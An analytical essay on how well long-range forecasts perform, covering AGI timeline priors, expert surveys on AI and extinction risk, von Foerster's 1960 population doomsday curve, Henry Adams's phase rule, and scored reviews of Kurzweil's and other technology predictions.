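Davidson starts from Laplace's rule but thinks it far too optimistic. Applied in 1956 with one-year trials, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, which nobody familiar with ambitious research would accept. The early predictions also depend on the length of a trial. Two-year trials lower the ten-year figure to 83%, and monthly trials raise it to 99%.

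His remedy is to replace the initial 50% with a lower figure based on reference classes. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, a prior being the probability someone assigns before looking at the detailed evidence. The forecaster chooses when to start counting, what counts as a trial, how likely the first trial was to succeed, and how quickly failures should change her mind. On Davidson's usual setting for the last of these, a first-trial chance of 1/N means that after *n* failures the chance of *m* more is

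(N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1).

With N = 2, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice is N = 300 for trials of one year, which amounts to thinking in 1956 that AGI was as likely as not to take about 300 years. Applying the formula to 70 years of failure and the next twenty years shows how much the reference class matters:

| Basis for the first-year chance | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2046 |
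|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 22% |
| Ambitious technologies, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 14% |
| Developments that transformed work and society (an upper limit) | 1/130 | 9% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 8% |
| Ambitious technologies, conservative reading | 1/300 | 5% |
| Ambitious technologies, lowest reading | 1/3,000 | 0.6% |

Seventy years of failure count little against AGI if the task looked hard from the start. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she first put the daily chance of rain at 1/2, her estimate should fall to 1/12, but if she first put it at 1/50, it should fall only to 1/60. In the same way, 70 years of failure lower an initial yearly chance of 1/300 only to 1/370. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must therefore have a reason other than the failures, such as a belief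 that AGI was always going to take many centuries.

Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted growth in the total years of work by AI researchers, and 15% when he counted growth in computing. He combined these, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He set the weights by intuition and calls all his arguments from reference classes fairly weak.

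A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, calls the method useless. The reader argues that no clear-cut event corresponds to a "first trial" and that the first trial's chance of success has no sensible bearing on later ones. Davidson agrees that treating research as a series of independent trials is unrealistic, but replies that the trials are only a way of spreading probability over the amounts of effort AGI might take. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, its yearly chances of AGI came within a factor of two of the simpler model's. That answers part of the objection, but someone still has to decide how hard the steps are.

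A more serious limit is that the method deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its short-term predictions too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It may now make them too low. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), as of November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

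Davidson meant for others to update his prior with evidence like this. Suppose someone starts at 5% for AGI by 2046 and judges that today's systems are ten times as likely to exist if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. Her odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, which is a probability of 34%. With a factor of three, she gets 14%. The factor then matters as much as the prior, and she can't get it from a reference class.

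### Should governments use such numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, which some people cite as a reason to restrict its development. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only from past cases, a theory, or her own judgment, and that all three fail in this case.

People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Records of harm from existing AI don't solve the problem either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal observes that a trend line of deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the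 future technology people are worried about.

Theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and physics gives an idea of how large an asteroid would have to be to cause one. Nobody has found a comparable relation for AI.

That leaves judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", an expert in forecasting, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart. Temperament may explain some of the difference. Fisher and Severini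 quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

Track records can't show who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million scored forecasts to detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%, even to far rarer events.

Their conclusion concerns politics as much as statistics. They largely agree that one may assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to companies or academics doing so. But they hold that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting access to open AI models, on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

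Defenders of subjective probability can reply that everyone who has to act makes such guesses. Someone could be offered a choice between a prize if a singularity comes by 2045 and the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls. If she prefers the urn when 500 balls are red, but prefers the bet on a singularity when only one is red, she is treating the probability of a singularity by 2045 as between 0.1% and 50%. More comparisons would narrow the range, though perhaps never to a single number.

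Governments have to choose too, and leaving AI unrestricted is one of the options. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on the essay at its earlier site, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asks how they can say this confidently if the uncertainty is as deep as they claim. Narayanan and Kapoor promise an argument later in the series, but in this essay their policy rests on the kind of judgment they reject in others.

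*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numbers make forecasters accountable, because others can see who has predicted AI progress well. That is a good reason to estimate the probability of near-term milestones, a practice Narayanan and Kapoor accept, but a weaker reason to estimate the probability of extinction.

The urn example shows that a range of probabilities can describe a person's beliefs and guide her own decisions. It doesn't justify imposing her range on people who would choose differently, and Narayanan and Kapoor say a government needs that justification. Their argument also doesn't show that the danger is small, since a poorly supported guess of 10% could be too low.

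### What expert surveys measure

The combined judgment of many experts might carry more authority than one person's. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Those who did not reply may think differently, and AI Impacts suspects that the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those venues.

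The survey's respondents estimated the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median was 2098, 56 years later. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

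*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted, explains a similar gap in the previous round by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the question asks when occupations *could* be automated, so deployment shouldn't matter. Perhaps people picture a surgeon or a priest when asked about occupations, and a computer when asked about tasks. AI Impacts says the reason is unclear.

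*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous, larger round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, compared with 2059 and 2164 in 2022. The questions stayed almost the same from round to round, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so opinions probably did change. But ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and revisions that thousands of people make after the same event are not independent pieces of evidence.

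The predicted date is much earlier under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% said that AGI already exists, another 44% expected it within five years, and 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These figures add up to about 118%, so at least 18% must believe both that AGI will take a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. Most of these people are presumably predicting a discovery that they can't describe. Popper's argument permits such a prediction but provides no way to date the discovery.

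These surveys are decent evidence that many AI researchers take dates in the 2040s or earlier seriously, so Kurzweil's timetable is no longer eccentric. They are much weaker evidence about when the machines will be built. If changing a question's wording can move the median by half a century, many respondents probably have no settled expectation to measure.

The answers on extinction look no more stable. Portfolio reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

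### Preparing without a number

Nordmann thinks people should spend less time on such questions because they distract from moral problems that technology already raises. He also thinks experts let extravagant claims pass because ambitious projects now combine several sciences. An engineer has to take a physiologist's promises on trust, and vice versa, and neither has much reason to challenge a vision that helps them all get funding. If he is right, agreement between experts from different fields is weaker evidence than it looks.

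*Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes a similar charge against forecasts of extinction and recommends dismissing low-confidence long-range forecasts. But Nordmann gives no evidence for the empirical claim that worrying about the distant future reduces attention to present problems. Even if it does, the distant problem could still be the one that gets too little attention.

The economist Daron Acemoglu took a more practical approach by limiting his forecast to ten years. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over the following decade. For that period he could start from the tasks existing systems can do and the cost of automating them, without guessing what future systems will be like. The limit makes his estimate easier to defend, but the estimate doesn't cover anything after the tenth year. A reader who takes it to mean that nothing will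 change after that is making a long-range prediction that Acemoglu chose not to make.

Sarma and colleagues propose planning for AGI the way defence staff plan for a war over Taiwan. Those planners pick scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with, and prepare for them without waiting for everyone to agree on the probability.

Cheap precautions need only a rough estimate of the probability, while expensive ones, such as halting AI development, need a much better one. Suppose a $1 billion programme would prevent 1% of a $10 trillion loss, saving $100 billion if the event happens. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of the event is above 1%, so two people who put the chance at 5% and 22% can both support it without settling their disagreement. If the programme costs $10 billion, the chance has to be above 10%, and only the person who puts it at 22% has reason to support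 it.

The calculation also goes wrong if the possible loss has no limit. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people count all the lives that might ever follow ours, so that even a minute chance of extinction outweighs everything else. The two compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They prefer policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepts this but sets a stricter test, that the policies must also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

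Scenario planning still needs some sense of probability, because planners have to exclude implausible scenarios such as an alien invasion. Rules with a threshold need probabilities even more. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. In the study it describes, 272 experts put 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk above that level. But they counted either a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so a risk above the threshold may be much less severe than the word "catastrophe" suggests.

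Sarma and colleagues also want governments to agree in advance on signs that should make them revise their plans. One is that AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. This sign would need careful wording, because Anthropic's figures fall well below or well above half depending on how much human involvement is allowed. AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, while *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives more than 90% for work in which AI at least collaborates.

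## What became of the singularity forecasts whose dates have passed?

Some forecasts can now be checked because their dates have passed. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but none had been built when he died in 2009. Vinge's thirty-year forecast reached its date in 2023, although he had said he would not be surprised to wait until 2030.

One or two failed forecasts are weak evidence about a method. Other forecasts include an equation that anyone can check against later figures, or a list of predictions long enough to score.

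### Infinity on 13 November 2026

The most precise date comes from the 1960 population curve, which concerned people, not AI. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, if growth continued as before. The date passed without this happening (UA.News, *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, 2026). The forecast matters here because its curve, unlike Kurzweil's, has a true mathematical singularity, and because it used a far longer run of data than his.

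Von Foerster and his students collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 from encyclopaedias, almanacs, a United Nations bulletin and the work of earlier demographers. They discarded any estimate that looked like a copy of another.

They also proposed a mechanism. Let *N* be the population and *a* the yearly births minus deaths per person, so that the population grows by *aN* a year. A constant *a* gives exponential growth, and an *a* that falls with crowding gives logistic growth, as with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his students argued that people differ from fruit flies because they can talk. A larger population can form larger coalitions against nature, and so live better and grow faster. They therefore let *a* rise with *N*:

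a = a₀ · N^(1/k).

The solution is a hyperbolic curve, N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where t₀ is the date of infinity. Fitting it to the data by least squares gave

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

and the estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. With an exponent this close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time that remains. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own exponent gives 0.503. The slip doesn't affect the date.)

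The 0.87 in the paper's date falls in mid-November, but the margin of five and a half years either side is too wide to justify naming a day. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* says that he supposedly chose it as a joke.

Here is what the full equation gives for the middle of each year, beside United Nations estimates of the actual population.

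| Year | Fitted curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.8 |

This forecast was remarkably good for thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) appears to follow, considers it more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' projections. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, the mathematician Willms notes that the population was ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. By the equation above, that lead had almost disappeared by then, since the forecast and the actual population were both about 5.6 billion. After that, the forecast rose much faster than the population.

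Even with t₀ moved to 2032, the late end of the margin of error, and the other constants unchanged, the forecast gives about 15 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the real number.

### The growth rate turned first

The forecast's mechanism stopped working long before the early 1990s, although the table makes the forecast appear to have worked until then. Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021) gives the years in which the population reached successive billions, which is enough to compare the average growth rate with the rate the curve required.

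| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987–2011 | 1.4% | 3.8% |

The growth rate must always rise on the curve, but the actual rate peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, as reported by UA.News. The population was then growing faster than the equation required, so it rose above the curve and stayed above it until about 1993.

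A forecaster who plotted only the number of people would have seen nothing wrong for three decades. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was correct, but for more than ten years the population had been growing more slowly than the curve required. Anyone who also plotted the growth rate could have seen in the late 1970s that the population was likely to fall behind the curve.

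The trend turned because people had smaller families as they grew richer and fewer of their children died. The paper had assumed that better living conditions would keep raising the surplus of births over deaths. Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026) quotes MacEachern as saying that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

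That is nearly what von Foerster and his students had asked for. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control on population that would work like a thermostat, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half. They mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Perhaps the forecast helped prevent what it predicted, but one article in *Science* can't have had much effect. Alarm about population did encourage governments to pay for family planning, some of it brutally coercive, but birth rates also fell in countries with no such programme.

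The paper was right on one major point, the food supply. It sided with the optimists who thought food production would keep pace with population, and predicted that its authors' great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Food production has kept pace, even though the population has more than doubled since.

The blogger Scott Alexander retold the story in an essay (Slate Star Codex Podcast, 2019), crediting most of its good ideas to Christiano. He treats the 1960s as the point when a singularity was cancelled. For most of history, more people produced more inventions, which increased the food supply, which in turn supported more people. The loop broke once prosperity stopped leading to more children. Alexander, who labels the essay very speculative, suggests that machines able to do research could restore the loop, because money can buy machines without anyone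 having to raise them. This is another form of Good's feedback loop, and we can't learn from the population record whether it would work. The record does show that a loop can run for a very long time and then stop within a generation. This one could stop because it depended on people having more children when they had more food, a habit they were free to change.

### What the demographers said

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* called von Foerster "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". In 1961 Ansley Coale, one of the best-known demographers, wrote to *Science* that most of his colleagues had taken von Foerster's paper for a joke and that its theory could not survive scrutiny. According to Sciencing, von Foerster and his students replied that the equation was meant to show that births and deaths alone can't explain human population growth as they might explain the growth of a fruit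 fly population. They added that Coale should ask a physicist to help him with the equations if he was still confused.

Other critics objected that there is a limit to how fast human populations can grow, and simple arithmetic supports them. Demographers rarely record more than about 50 births a year for every thousand people. At that rate, a population would grow by only about 5% a year even if nobody died. The curve requires faster growth than that from 2007 onwards, and 15% a year by 2020. So anyone could have known in 1960 that the curve would fail by the early twenty-first century.

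This objection sets a latest date by which the forecast must fail, but it does not bear on the forecast's accuracy in the decades before then. Von Foerster's forecasts were more accurate than those of many of the specialists for most of his critics' careers. Coale was right that the theory was bad, but it still produced good forecasts for thirty years.

The authors' other defence was that they had never made an unconditional forecast. The paper's subtitle contains the word "if", and the title of their 1962 reply contrasts "projections" with "forecasts". Read strictly, the claim is still true, because the population would have grown toward infinity if it had kept growing as before. But the paper also makes a forecast when it concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with the population for at least three more generations, as it had for a hundred. The conditional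 reading protects the equation by leaving open whether its condition would hold, which is what readers wanted to know.

### What two thousand years of data were worth

A trend that has held since the Roman Empire sounds far stronger than one that has held since the invention of the transistor, and von Foerster and his students used this to support their forecast. They said they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last data point, and that Charlemagne could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

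The 4% is a share of calendar time, which understates how far the forecast extrapolated. Measured in population doublings, the extrapolation was much longer than the record. The curve gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ and 2.7 billion in 1958, which is fewer than five doublings in nearly two millennia. Going from 1958 to 2020 along the same curve takes another three and a half doublings, and reaching infinity takes infinitely many.

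The imaginary forecasts attributed to Charlemagne and Napoleon come close to 2026, but 2026 was itself only the date that the full set of data produced. The comparison shows that the fitted date stabilized as data accumulated, but not that it was right.

The early data are also much weaker than the late ones. Nobody counted the world's population under Augustus, and most modern estimates put it between 170 and 300 million, roughly two or three times the figure on the curve. The fit also doesn't determine when the curve reaches infinity. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve, suggests moving the date to about 2100 and the exponent to 1.17, and calls the result a reasonably nice fit. This change in the exponent hardly shows on the chart, but it delays the predicted date by more than seventy years.

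As a bit of fun, the paper also runs the equation backwards to find "Adam", the date when the population was one, and gets about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. It sensibly explains that the equation assumes people who can communicate, an assumption that loses its meaning in the remote past. It does not consider whether the assumption might also lose its meaning in the near future. A good fit shows that some set of conditions held throughout the data, but not which conditions those were or whether they are about to change. In this case, one of them changed almost as soon as the paper was published.

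### Henry Adams takes a square root

Henry Adams had much less evidence to work with when he made his calculation in the 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. Fisher and Severini present him as an overlooked forerunner of the Singularitarians.

Adams had read about phases in physical chemistry, such as ice, water and steam, and decided that human thought passes through phases too. The Mechanical Phase began around 1600, with Galileo and his contemporaries, and ended around 1900, when the Electric Phase began. An Ethereal Phase would follow. To find out how long each would last, he proposed that every phase lasts the square root of the one before, counted in years:

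1. The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900.
2. The Electric Phase will last √300, or about 17 years, until 1917.
3. The Ethereal Phase will last √17, or about 4 years, and will bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921.

He was not sure that the Mechanical Phase had ended in 1900, so he also tried extending it by a hundred years, to 2000, which made it 400 years long. The square root of 400 is 20, which leads to 2020, and the square root of 20 is about four and a half, which leads to 2025 as the alternative to 1921.

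The rule has a fault that no data could mend. The square root of a length of time depends on the unit in which somebody measures it. Adams used years. With other units, the same 300 years give very different results:

| Unit | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Thought reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |

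Had Adams counted in months, his limit would have passed four years before he wrote the essay.

The rule also does not lead to a limit. Taking further square roots after the four-year phase gives phases of 2 years, then 1.4, then 1.2, and never less than one. The phases could continue forever, each lasting about a year. In Adams's forecast, thought stops in 1921 or 2025 only because he decided that the Ethereal Phase would be the last.

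Both dates have passed. Adams named nothing that an observer could measure, so it is hard to say exactly what failed to happen, but in 1921 physicists were about to develop quantum mechanics, and in 2025 nobody was saying that ideas had run out. Like a Singularitarian forecast, his essay describes intervals that shrink toward a date. But the intervals came from a formula he had picked, and only one of them, from 1600 to 1900, drew on any history.

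### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Critics who discuss single forecasts can always choose the silliest. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) instead examined a collection of 257 public predictions about AI, made between 1950 and 2012, that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Of these, 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI.

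People state such predictions in different ways, so Armstrong and Sotala reduced each one to a single year. They took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, or the year to which somebody gave a 50% chance. If somebody predicted only a partial AI, or a superhuman one, they used the date without adjusting it and hoped that the errors would roughly cancel. These rules are reasonable, but they discard a good deal of information. For instance, they would reduce Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 to 2017, which he never named.

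The psychologist James Shanteau's research on expertise gave reasons to expect the predictions to be poor. He found that quick feedback and practice on many similar problems help people become reliable experts. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, but a researcher who predicts human-level AI in twenty years waits about that long for a single result.

Armstrong and Sotala's results were much as they expected. The predicted dates disagreed by decades. The most common prediction, more than a third of the total, was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. It was popular in every period, among both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala found no clear difference between the two groups' predictions, or between predictions that had already failed and those whose dates had not yet passed.

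Suppose that every year since 1950 somebody had predicted that human-level AI was twenty years away. If it arrives in 2030, the 2010 prediction was exactly right, those from about 2005 to 2015 were close, and all the earlier ones were wrong. A community that always gives the same interval will therefore be wrong nearly all the time, and when it is eventually right, skill won't be the reason. So the twenty-year interval in a new forecast shouldn't count much for or against it.

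Armstrong and Sotala suspect that forecasters favor twenty years because it is near enough to make the work seem important and far enough off that nobody will hold them to the forecast. That seems plausible, though the data can't show it.

The collection contains only what people chose to say in public, and somebody who expects AI in 2150 has little reason to write an article about it, so the set could look too optimistic even if researchers' private opinions were sound. AI Impacts later re-examined the same data and found that people working specifically on AGI tended to expect it sooner than other AI researchers did. The simple division into experts and non-experts hides this difference. The AGI researchers may know more about the subject, or they may have chosen it because they were hopeful. For predictions made shortly before 2012, the favourite interval ends between 2027 and 2037, so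 the dates of a large share of the recent predictions have not yet passed.

### Do people predict within their own lifetimes?

Critics of Kurzweil often say that he needs the Singularity to come soon because he doesn't want to die. In 2007 Kevin Kelly gave the name "Maes–Garreau law" to the general version of this charge, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just inside the lifetime of the person making them. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She listed the people who had publicly predicted this and found that their dates matched the years in which they would turn seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hopefulness in the people he interviewed.

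Armstrong and Sotala could test this because they knew the ages of many of their predictors. If the law were true, the predicted dates should cluster shortly before each person's expected death. They found no such clustering. Some people expected AI decades before they were likely to die, and others well after.

We would expect that, given forecasters' habit of predicting AI in 15 to 25 years. The two popular jokes about AI forecasters can't both be strictly true. If a 40-year-old and a 70-year-old both say "twenty years", and both can expect to live to 80, the predicted date falls twenty years before the first forecaster's expected death and ten years after the second's.

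The well-known cases don't fit the law especially well either. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029, which fits, but 97 in 2045, a year he can expect to see only if medicine improves as quickly as he predicts. Adams was 71 when he gave two possible dates, one when he would be 83 and another when he would be 187. Maes may still have been right about her colleagues, since they were predicting their own escape from death, whereas the 95 predictions concern machines. In any case, a forecaster's fear of dying would be a reason to check his argument but would not show what is wrong with it.

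### Who marks Kurzweil's predictions?

Kurzweil's two famous dates have not yet arrived, but the dates of many of his smaller predictions have passed. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has a chapter describing the world of 2009 and another describing 2019, each with dozens of statements about computers, work, medicine and war. Although none of these statements predicts a singularity, they test the method behind his later dates, since he drew them from the same law of accelerating returns.

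Kurzweil twice graded his own predictions for 2009. In January 2010, replying to a critic, he counted 108 predictions and called 89 of them correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a couple of years. Together these made up 94% of the total. In October he published a longer report, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, which covered 147 predictions. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, the figure his admirers usually quote.

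Armstrong then organised an independent check. He divided the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers, mostly readers of the website LessWrong, to look up the facts and mark each statement true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for the 2019 chapter, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements.

| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | Share judged right |
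|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | about four in ten |
| Volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | about a quarter |

The same chapter about 2009 scored both 86% and about 40%, partly because assessors had to decide how to divide its prose into predictions (see the third column). A sentence with three claims could count once or three times. The scores also differ because Kurzweil gave full credit to 12 predictions that would come true a year or two after 2009. Without those, his own score falls from 86% to 78%.

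Most of the gap between Kurzweil's grades for his own forecasts and other people's seems to come from words like "typically" and "commonly". He wrote that people in 2009 would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. A grader who counts every chip in a phone, a camera and a music player can call that true, but one who counts only separate devices will call it false. Kurzweil also wrote that most text would come from speech recognition. The software worked fairly well in 2009, but hardly anyone wrote that way. A forecaster grading himself remembers what he meant and may naturally give himself credit because the technology exists, while a stranger can judge only the sentence, which says that most people use it.

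Neither percentage has a baseline. Safe statements, such as "computers will be smaller and more portable", would score highly without showing any foresight, while four in ten would be a respectable score for bold statements about a date ten years away. Nobody asked other people in 1999 how likely they thought each of Kurzweil's statements was, so we cannot tell whether his were safe or bold.

The comparison between the two volunteer scores is more useful, because similar people graded both chapters in a similar way. The share of predictions they judged right fell from about 40% at ten years to about 25% at twenty, and they marked roughly two-thirds of the 2019 predictions false or weakly false. Kurzweil had expected that by then people would rarely use paper books and documents and that reliable robots would be common in homes. Many of the predictions failed in the same way, because people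 still lived much as they had before even though the devices had improved about as much as hoped.

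## How accurate are technology forecasts made decades ahead?

The volunteers who graded Kurzweil judged fewer of his predictions correct for twenty years ahead than for ten. That is only one person's record, but a few researchers have graded other people's technology forecasts over long periods. Their results range from 14% to 76% correct, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they graded.

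### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges grade the list once the date had passed. According to Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the judges gave 1 to a remarkable prediction and 2 to a good one if it had come true, 3 to a prediction that might still happen, 4 to a wrong one and 5 to an absurd one. Forecasts with an average grade of 2 or lower counted as accurate, and about 45% met that standard.

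This rule mixes up how impressive a prediction was with whether it came true. If seven judges give a 2 and the eighth gives a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight think it came true. Four 1s and four 3s average exactly 2, so that forecast passes even though half the panel thinks it hasn't come true. The 45% is therefore a rough figure.

The judges gave some of their highest marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, and satellite broadcasts to the home. They gave their lowest marks to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its falling costs and rising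 power were already visible in 1967.

The economist John Kay drew a different lesson from the same book. In *the future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argues that someone who had projected the pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated progress only in electronics. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* also mentions computers and wireless telephones as exceptions to the rule that forecasts are too optimistic.

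Forecasters could underestimate computing and still score 80% on it because a forecast that something will happen by 2000 is right even if it happens much sooner, or on a much larger scale, than they imagined. Cautious forecasts are therefore more likely to be scored as correct. Kahn and Wiener's score shows that they knew which way computing was going, but not that they knew how fast.

They were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. That could be a loose remark, but they also described a second list of "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one are a probability of 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they considered the first hundred more likely than that.

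### Fourteen per cent or seventy-six?

The lowest score comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), in which Fye and colleagues graded forecasts from many sources. They counted a forecast as successful if the date of the event differed from the predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon. Of the forecasts up to ten years ahead, 38–39% succeeded, compared with 14% of those for eleven years or more. A longer 2012 report by Carie Mullins describes how they collected and graded the forecasts.

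The rule allows a wide margin at long range, accepting any year from 2033 to 2057 for a forecast made in 2005 about 2045. But it also fails forecasts whose events come too early, which can be harsh. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) complains that a follow-up study with the same design, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, treated every forecast as naming the year when something would first happen. On that reading, a 1967 forecast that people would have computers at home by 2000 was wrong, because people had them in the late 1970s.

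Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts, and only the time horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as fitting trends, were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. This is awkward for a singularity forecast, since a trend can help to date an event only if the event is going to occur. The forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, which doesn't support the common belief that forecasters always predict things too soon.

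The highest score comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields. A forecast was entirely true if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world, or if anyone was selling the system or using it, even experimentally. Graders could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

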